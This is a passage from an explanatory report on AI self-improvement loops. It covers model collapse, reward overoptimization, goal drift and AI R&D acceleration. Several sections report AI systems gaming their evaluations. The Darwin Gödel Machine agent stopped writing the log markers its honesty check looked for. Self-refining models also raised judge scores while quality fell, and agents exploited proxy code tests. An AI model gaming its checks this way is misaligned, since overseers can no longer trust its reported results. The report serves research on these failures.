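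Passing on more data delays the return to the prior but doesn't prevent it. With ten observations per generation, the chain switches from B to A about once in 530 generations and from A to B about once in 2,100, so it still spends 80% of its time on A.

Self-refinement usually keeps the original task in the prompt, which is like also showing every learner the same real observation. If that observation is b, the chain settles on A 31% of the time. That is much better than 80% when B is true, but a single learner who saw b once would also give A a 31% probability, so the rest of the chain adds nothing.

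These results hold only if learners choose hypotheses at random according to their confidence in each. If every learner adopted the more likely hypothesis, the chain in the example would spend equal time on A and B. With a 95% prior for A, it would settle on A permanently. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) compares these two ways of choosing in language models. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, so a chain of them can end in model collapse instead of reaching the prior.

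People behave much as the theorem predicts. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes an experiment in which participants learned how one quantity depended on another, and each passed what they had learned on to the next. Within four generations, the chains of participants converged on a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first participant had seen.

Outside pressure can change the endpoint. The same paper cites work by Kirby and colleagues on invented languages. Chains produced degenerate languages when participants didn't have to communicate, and languages built from reusable parts when they did.

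### Conversations between copies of a model

Language models that talk to each other also tend to settle into characteristic patterns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. In some debates, both speakers were copies of one model, one assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic, so the result reflected how the model talked more than what it talked about.

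Conversations between copies of the same model started out similar across models, then diverged. For every model, the squared distance from its final replies to those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own. The pattern remained when the speakers had no sides to defend, and repeated runs ended with similar replies. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, often commented on the conversation itself, while copies of Grok 4.1 argued more and agreed less.

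In conversations between two different models, the final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model was paired with a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. Adding a second model therefore changes where a conversation ends, but the result may mostly reflect whichever model shifts less easily.

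In the best-known case, which Anthropic reported in 2025, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges made up largely of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly intensifies the other's positive tone, and this builds up over many turns.

Ko and Geiping's results suggest that this kind of amplification isn't universal. They asked the models for their opinions after every turn. Copies without assigned sides settled at different levels of support, but they didn't keep moving towards extremes.

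These conversations had no score or task, so they show only that a loop can settle somewhere specific to the model. Twenty turns also can't show that the endpoint would last. Some loops never reach a single endpoint. In earlier work that Ko and Geiping cite, repeated paraphrasing ended in a cycle between two versions of a text.

### Translations that drift towards the reviser's style

Translation is a better test of whether the endpoint is good, because people can compare the result with the original. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models revise literary translations in seven language pairs for up to four rounds.

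Professional translators then assessed the work of four of the models. A simple request to improve the translation raised the overall score for all four. Fluency, style and terminology improved for every model, but accuracy improved for only one and fell slightly for the other three. In a separate comparison of DeepSeek-V3's first and revised translations, translators who had a preference chose the revised version 97.5% of the time for fluency. For accuracy, they chose it 92.5% of the time in Spanish but only 52% in German.

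To find out what determines the endpoint, the researchers paired a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with a weak one, Qwen2.5-14B. Another model scored the translations out of 100:

| First draft by | Revised by | First draft | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | 64.8 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 85.7 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 | 66.1 |

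The two first drafts were 20.9 points apart. After DeepSeek-V3 revised both, the gap was only 1.5 points, so the reviser mattered far more than the draft. Qwen made the better draft worse, but after three rounds that draft still scored well above Qwen's own translation. This resembles a chain of learners that is still converging on the prior, with some influence left from the starting point.

Tan, Zhu and colleagues describe revision as moving towards text the reviser prefers, rather than searching for errors. When DeepSeek-V3 revised translations, its confidence in a word was almost useless for predicting whether it would change that word. After four rounds of sentence-by-sentence revision, the average probability it gave each token had risen by about 6% when it scored the translation alone, but had fallen by about 16% when it also saw the original. The text had become more natural as writing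 but less likely as a translation of its source.

### How a rising score separates from quality

A loop that selects for a score also favors work that the judge overrates. Suppose the score is the true quality plus a random error, and quality and error vary by the same amount. Work that scores 2 points above the mean is then, on average, only 1 point above the mean in quality. Choosing high-scoring work still helps in this case, but quality rises less than the score. Quality can fall if the loop finds features that raise the score but make the work worse.

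*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one reward model in place of human judgment and trained others to imitate it. Optimising answers against an imitation eventually lowered the scores the original gave them. This happened with reinforcement learning, but also without further training, when the system only generated several answers and kept the one the imitation scored highest.

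For reinforcement learning, the true score roughly followed a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives as

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β). Whatever the two constants are, the whole gain is therefore gone at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaked. The 2024 paper found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

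Self-refinement can produce the same split without changing any weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. The same model scored each essay and rewrote it five times. Human readers scored the essays using the same criteria, and no reader saw two versions of an essay from the same loop.

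With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high while the human scores fell in the last round. The judge and the humans agreed strongly only on grammar and punctuation. A fresh copy of the judge, which was given one essay at a time and none of the history, gave scores close to the human ones. The model could therefore still judge the essays reasonably well, but only outside the refinement loop.

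Whether the author and judge shared the same history seemed to matter more than how long that history was. The judge's scores clearly diverged from the human readers' scores when author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, even just one. When one was given three rounds and the other one, the difference was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads author and judge to make the same mistakes in interpreting the criteria.

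GPT-4 had a smaller gap, and human scores for its later essays were rising. These models are old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones. But later work has found the same problem in other settings.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on its own verdicts about school arithmetic. In one run, the share of answers it approved rose from 65% to 81%, while the share that were correct went from 24.2% to 23.4%. A judge from another model family also accepted more of the model's wrong answers, 61.7% after the training compared with 34.5% before. The approval rate rose sharply in three of five runs and fell in the other two.

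A verifier that solved each problem without first seeing the model's answer was much harder to mislead and accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers, but training on its verdicts didn't make the model clearly more accurate either.

A score can also rise because the system learns which wording the judge scores highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote a model's instructions to raise the judge's scores for its explanations. The judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the program made the model start every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the examples used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

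Replacing the judge with a measurement doesn't remove the problem if the measurement is a poor substitute for the real goal. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues examined agents that repeatedly optimised code against an easy-to-run test. On KernelBench, where the task is to make code run faster on graphics chips, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the test result without improving performance on the real task. The figure was 46.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

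### How the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed an honesty check

The clearest example of a self-modifying system defeating its own evaluation comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues noticed that its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when given a very long prompt, sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one case the output showed six tests passing when the model hadn't run any.

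They gave the system the goal of fixing this, and set up a check:

1. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code wrote special markers in the log.
2. A separate program looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they could only be imitations.
3. An agent earned up to 2 points per task, for avoiding imitations and then for using real tools in every call.

The search ran for 150 rounds. One agent scored 1.67 by making real progress, for example by removing invented tool results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still had the original problem. It got the perfect score because it had stopped writing the markers that the checking program looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone.

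The agent may not have meant to cheat. A comment in its new code described the change as "Use structured format instead of text markers", which reads like routine tidying. The search favours high scores without information about how agents got them, so an accidental exploit does as well as a deliberate one.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the program was visible. Hiding it wasn't enough to prevent the gaming, because the agents could still edit the code that produced the evidence, so the verdict of a check outside the model still depended on something the model controlled.

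### Systems that revise their own standard

A system might go further and change what counts as success. The Generalized Agent Iteration framework helps sort these designs by whether the improver is inside the agent and whether the standard for success is outside it.

In Self-Refine, the model follows a fixed procedure that people wrote, but it judges its own output. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite the code that makes improvements and are scored on benchmark tests. The riskiest combination is an agent that controls both the procedure and the standard. A rising score may then mean that the agent has improved or that the standard has become easier.

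Designers can easily give an agent control over its own evaluation by accident. The improver, as Liu and colleagues define it, also evaluates the changes it proposes, so an agent that can edit the whole improver can edit the evaluation too, unless designers keep the evaluation separate. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) advises researchers to record versions of the system, its update procedure and its evaluation separately, and to identify any part of the evaluation that stays fixed.

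Letting a standard change makes sense because a system that meets a fixed standard has nothing more to gain from it, and because tasks such as writing a research paper may have no adequate benchmark. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) therefore improves evaluators alongside the agents they score. It divides the search into periods called epochs. The objective stays fixed within each epoch, so the system can compare agents fairly, but may change between epochs.

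On two coding benchmarks, agents from this search did better than those from an earlier system that lacked evolving evaluators. Correct results were available for these benchmarks, so the new evaluators added to an outside signal rather than replacing it. The paper also reports improvements in writing papers and proofs, where a fixed benchmark can't score the work directly.

Progress is harder to measure across epochs. If an agent scores 70 under the old evaluator and its successor scores 80 under the new one, the difference could come from the agent or the evaluator. Scoring both agents with both evaluators would help. But if the evaluators rank the agents differently, choosing between the rankings requires a further standard.

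*Verify by Doing* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. Its agent and evaluator revise their instructions, checklists and skills while working on a task, without outside feedback. The task requirements, permissions and rules for accepting a change stay fixed, so the evaluator can find better ways to check whether the work meets the requirements but can't relax them.

### Whether misalignment builds up over generations

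Small departures from the intended goal matter more if each generation inherits them. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a lasting fault, the chance of at least one after 100 updates is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A fault in how a system chooses its updates could also make later faults more likely. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their own agents.

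Gong and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the standard never changes, because a fixed but biased evaluator keeps selecting for the same bias. A saved skill can also become dangerous when its summary leaves out the conditions that made it safe.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a system's goals can drift without anyone attacking it. In their construction, an agent can solve ten tasks, but too slowly to pass any of them on a timed test, so it scores 0. The first update makes it fast on one task and breaks another, which raises the test score to 1 and lowers the number of tasks it can solve to 9. After five such updates, each correctly measured as an improvement on the timed test, the score has risen from 0 to 5 and the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 10 to 5.

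This proves that steady drift is possible, but not that it is common. An occasional test with a longer time limit would be a simple remedy in this example, because it would reveal the loss.

Moser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no automatic check that always gives an answer can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof builds a program that runs the check on itself and then works properly only if the check rejects it, so the check either accepts a bad update or rejects a good one. A time limit on the program rules out this construction, because running the check takes too long, but it doesn't prevent the drift in the ten-task example. The theorem covers the worst case and applies only to automatic checks, so it doesn't rule out having people decide which updates to accept.

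Direct evidence of drift in language models is recent. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that models became misaligned over successive rounds of training on their own outputs. The models showed no sign of misalignment at the start, their initial outputs were safe, and nobody had added harmful data.

But the experiments covered only two model families, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the cause is still unclear. The paper also leaves open whether the same thing happens when the training aims to improve a model's abilities. It therefore shows that misalignment can accumulate in one kind of loop, but not how likely this is in the systems developers use.

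Those who think drift is manageable propose to measure it and stop the loop when it grows too large. *SAHOO* (2026) introduces a Goal Drift Index, which combines measures of change in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of a system's outputs. The paper also adds constraints that must hold regardless of any gain in ability, and estimates of when further improvement risks undoing earlier gains.

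If an audit of this kind after every update caught 90% of the faults in the earlier example, the chance of a lasting fault after 100 updates would fall from 63% to about 10%. But repeating the audit wouldn't remove faults that it can't recognise. An index of change can't by itself distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, and it can miss a system that was wrong from the start. *SAHOO* leaves for future work how well its drift detection resists a system that tries to evade it.

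Designers can also judge the system by a standard it can't access or change. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) uses an independent evaluator that the improvement procedure can't read, train on or change. In AIDE², the self-rewriting research agent described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents see a public score while they work, but a private grade determines which rewrites are kept. In an eight-day run, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of a human-designed version.

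AIDE²'s results show that a system can improve without controlling its own standard. But the private grade, like any benchmark a loop uses for selection, becomes less independent with use. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a larger budget. How fast drift can grow when a system adapts to the testing schedule is still an open problem.

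## Can AI systems supply their own outside checks?

Some researchers expect AI systems to get outside checks for themselves by running code, experiments and proof checkers, without waiting for a person. A system that can run a program, for example, doesn't have to guess whether the program works. These researchers therefore think self-refinement without outside checks is the wrong case to worry about.

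### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI is running out of human data worth imitating and will have to learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions. They distinguish rewards based on a person's prior judgment from rewards that measure what happened. For example, a coach who scores an exercise plan after reading it is predicting whether it will work, while a heart-rate monitor records the plan's actual effect. An agent that learns only from the coach's scores can't discover that an exercise the coach dislikes is the best one.

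On this view, the information-theoretic limit on closed loops is real but doesn't apply to an agent that takes measurements, because such an agent isn't in a closed loop.

Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* applies similar reasoning to AI research. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Anthropic argues that its model Claude now excels at this work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. With enough computing power, the trend could lead to a system that designs and builds its own successor, though Anthropic considers this outcome avoidable and says it has not happened yet. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the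 chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

### What such systems have achieved

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an early success of this kind. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the system builds on the programs that score well. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs. The system runs its own checks, but people have to write the evaluator and decide what it measures.

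In mathematics, one proof checker can be used for every problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version that the proof checker Lean had accepted. The same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that this proof also came with a Lean check. Aletheia's approval of its own work was much weaker evidence, since more than two thirds of the approved Erdős proofs that experts could grade were wrong.

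It is less clear how much Lean helped with the search. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on October 18, and the Lean version followed a day later. The models may have found the proof by criticising their own reasoning in natural language, in which case Lean made the result trustworthy but did not help find it.

Research on AI itself is harder to check, because each result is a trained model and each test is expensive. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, describe an Amazon system that worked on post-training a 30-billion-parameter model for a public competition on logic puzzles. People built and checked the starting code, then left the system alone for four rounds. Each round went as follows:

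1. Eight identical agents started from the same code. One reran the baseline to measure random variation, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change.
2. The agents edited the training recipe or the data, trained models, and scored them on an internal development set.
3. Another agent summarised the results and fetched scores from the competition's public leaderboard.
4. A "meta agent" rewrote the search instructions for the next round, under rules that it couldn't change.

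| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score ranked eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87. In round three, the agents raised the development score by focusing on equation puzzles, where the model looked weakest, but the leaderboard score barely changed. When they gave those puzzles less weight, the development score for equations fell but the leaderboard score didn't. The meta agent then asked for changes that would improve the leaderboard score even if they lowered the development score.

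Shi and colleagues count this as a discovery because the system changed what it treated as evidence. But the system could notice the problem only because it had an outside score from the leaderboard and a human-written rule required it to trust that score over its own. Without the leaderboard, round three would have looked like a success. The result also comes from a single run, and the system was ranked on the same leaderboard it used to guide its changes.

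Anthropic's examples divide the work in a similar way. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number itself.)

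In a more open-ended test, Claude agents looked for ways to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

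### How much checking is enough

Outside checks can be slow or expensive, so it is useful to know how few a self-refinement loop needs. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) tested three small models in 144 runs of ten revisions each. The models worked alone in half of the runs and received one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, in round three of the rest.

DeVilling measured how much the text changed from one round to the next, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Without a check, the average change fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. With a check, it rose from 0.148 just before the check to 0.190 just after it. DeVilling concludes that without outside contact, reflection turns into rewording.

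But a model can change its text without improving it. A model that has found the right answer should stop changing it, and new material in the prompt can cause a rewrite whether or not it helps. DeVilling says, without giving figures, that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or slipped when the models worked alone, and reports no accuracy for the runs with a check. So the study doesn't show that a single check makes answers better. Even constant checking isn't always enough, since Lin's model collapsed while training on real test results.

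The quality of the check matters as well as the number of checks. Suppose a system keeps trying until a check approves its answer. Each attempt is right with probability p, and the check approves right answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f. The share of approved answers that are right is

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts give the system more chances to get an answer approved, but they don't make an approved answer more likely to be right.

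More attempts can even make the approved answers less accurate when some problems are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 500 problems on any attempt, and can never solve another 500. The check approves every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. After one attempt at each problem, the system has about 250 right answers and 38 wrong ones, so 87% of the approved answers are right. If it retries each problem until the check approves an answer, up to 100 attempts, it ends with about 476 right answers and 521 wrong ones, and only 48% are right. Most of the new approvals are wrong answers to problems the model can't solve, because each extra attempt gives the check another chance to approve a wrong answer.

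In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested models on two standard sets of programming problems with incomplete tests, and found that weaker models more often wrote wrong programs that passed. A weak model that resamples until it passes therefore can't match the accuracy of a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model, however many attempts it makes. A proof checker avoids this limit because it never accepts an invalid proof.

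### Tests that a model writes for itself

For most software, nobody has written a complete set of tests, so a system working alone has to write its own. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, try to make such tests reliable without any known answers:

1. The model writes 16 programs for a problem and 16 tests. It aims half of the tests at mistakes that a plausible solution might make.
2. It works out the expected result of each test four times, and keeps the test only if at least three results agree.
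3. The system runs every program on every test. It replaces programs that fail everything, and has the model repair others using a test that most programs pass.
4. It replaces the test with the least support among the programs, along with tests that every program passes or every program fails, since these can't separate good programs from bad ones.
5. After at most five rounds, it chooses the program that passes the most tests. To break a tie, it runs the leading programs on random inputs and chooses from the largest group whose outputs agree.

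With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3% across four sets of programming problems. The accuracy of the chosen program rose from 22.1% to 33.2%. The average program's accuracy rose much less, from 19.0% to 23.3%, so most of the gain came from choosing better among the programs.

Like a majority vote, the method relies on wrong programs failing in different ways. If the tests and most of the programs treat 1900 as a leap year, a program that gets the date right will lose. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a test no program passes may expose a mistake they all share, but the system eventually replaces such tests.

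The gains from self-written tests depend on how strong the model is. If a model is too weak, so many of its tests are wrong that passing more of them doesn't indicate a better program. If it is very strong, few of its programs need repair. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, gained only 2.5 points on average, from 65.7% to 68.2%, but on the hardest set of problems its score rose from 39.3% to 50.0%. Self-written tests therefore seem most useful on problems that a model can solve sometimes but not reliably.

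### Whether open-ended research can be checked

An experiment can run without errors and still fail to test the hypothesis. For example, if evaluation data has leaked into training, the result doesn't measure what the experiment was meant to measure. A research system therefore has to judge whether an experiment is worth believing, which it can't do just by running the experiment.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested this judgment on 1,099 research proposals. They took the proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and removed the results. The reviewers' scores for soundness determined which proposals counted as sound. Twelve models then judged whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis:

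| Instructions | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% |

If half of all proposals were sound, about 55% of those approved under the standard instructions would be sound, and about 65% under the strict ones. Asking for strictness therefore helps a little, but it also leads the models to reject most of the sound proposals. GPT-5.4 was the most balanced model under the standard instructions, but under the strict ones it rejected every proposal.

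The ICLR reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their scores, so Ho and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. There is no comparable figure for how often people make this mistake. The models could recognise obvious faults, though. When Ho and colleagues changed 100 sound proposals so that the experiments plainly didn't match the hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

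Anthropic has tested a related skill, choosing the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued an unproductive approach, and showed Claude models only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the human's choice or the model's suggestion was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. Seeing the outcome gave the judge useful outside information, but it might also favour suggestions that resemble its own.

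Results on real work are mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. People can test serving code by running it, so access to a check can't be the only thing that makes a task easy.

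In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI held six recent models to a stricter standard, the quality of work it expects from its own employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A system with this bias would keep its own report over a better one written by a person.

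In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the idea that AI research could be automated, but they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. Anthropic replies to this kind of objection that research judgment may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. Even if they never do, people who choose directions while Claude does the rest could each steer far more research than before.

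### How much AI has sped up AI research

The best outside evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It had access to internal data and interviewed staff, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

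METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. One index of benchmark results showed a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

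METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. The figures come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so they may not apply to open-ended work. METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks on their own, so its estimate reflects how much AI speeds up research that people direct.

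Measures of output are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that researchers may still have become more than twice as productive, though some METR staff disagree with the note.

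Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code suggests that other work limits output less strictly than this, or that much of the new code is worth less. Kwa lists several possible reasons the code could be worth less, including that AI may write longer programs to do the same job, or that people may be using it for minor tools they would never have bothered to write.

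### Whether computing power will limit the acceleration

When one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit the overall speed, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole process becomes only about 5.3 times faster, and no speedup of that 90% can make the process more than 10 times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit with code review, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. It now has Claude review every change as well. In a retrospective test, Claude's reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website.

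Researchers can automate review, but they can't automate away the computing power that experiments need. Economists describe the relationship with a formula such as

R = (½Lᵖ + ½Kᵖ)^(1/p)

where R is research output, L is research labour, whether human or AI, K is the computing power available for experiments, and p sets how easily one can replace the other. Suppose that L and K both start at 1, and AI then multiplies L by 100 while K stays the same:

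| p | How easily labour replaces compute | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Easily | 30 times |
| Close to 0 | Moderately | 10 times |
| −1 | With difficulty | 2 times |

In the last case, even unlimited labour could at most double output. The range of outcomes explains why people who agree about what AI can do disagree about how fast it will advance.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether labour can replace compute in AI research, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute could replace each other, which would allow rapid progress from better software alone. In a second model, which accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute as the largest models grow, the two were complements, so a shortage of compute would hold research back. They couldn't tell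 from the data which model was right.

Even if labour can replace compute, progress accelerates only if new improvements don't become too hard to find. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software r times, and that the number of AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run is proportional to that efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up only if r is greater than 1. For example, successive doublings might take 12, 8.5 and 6 months if r = 2, but 12, 24 and 48 months if r = 0.5. In July 2026, METR published a discussion by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of a newer model of whether this kind of feedback could sustain itself.

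Much of the dispute is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Shi and colleagues estimate very roughly that an experiment on their 30-billion-parameter model costs a thousand times as much as one on a model the size of GPT-2, where an agent can repeat every test until the noise averages out. If small experiments predict what happens in large models, millions of AI researchers could make rapid progress on existing chips. But a small experiment is an imperfect check on a large model. The 97% result from Anthropic's agents, for example, didn't carry over cleanly to production scale.
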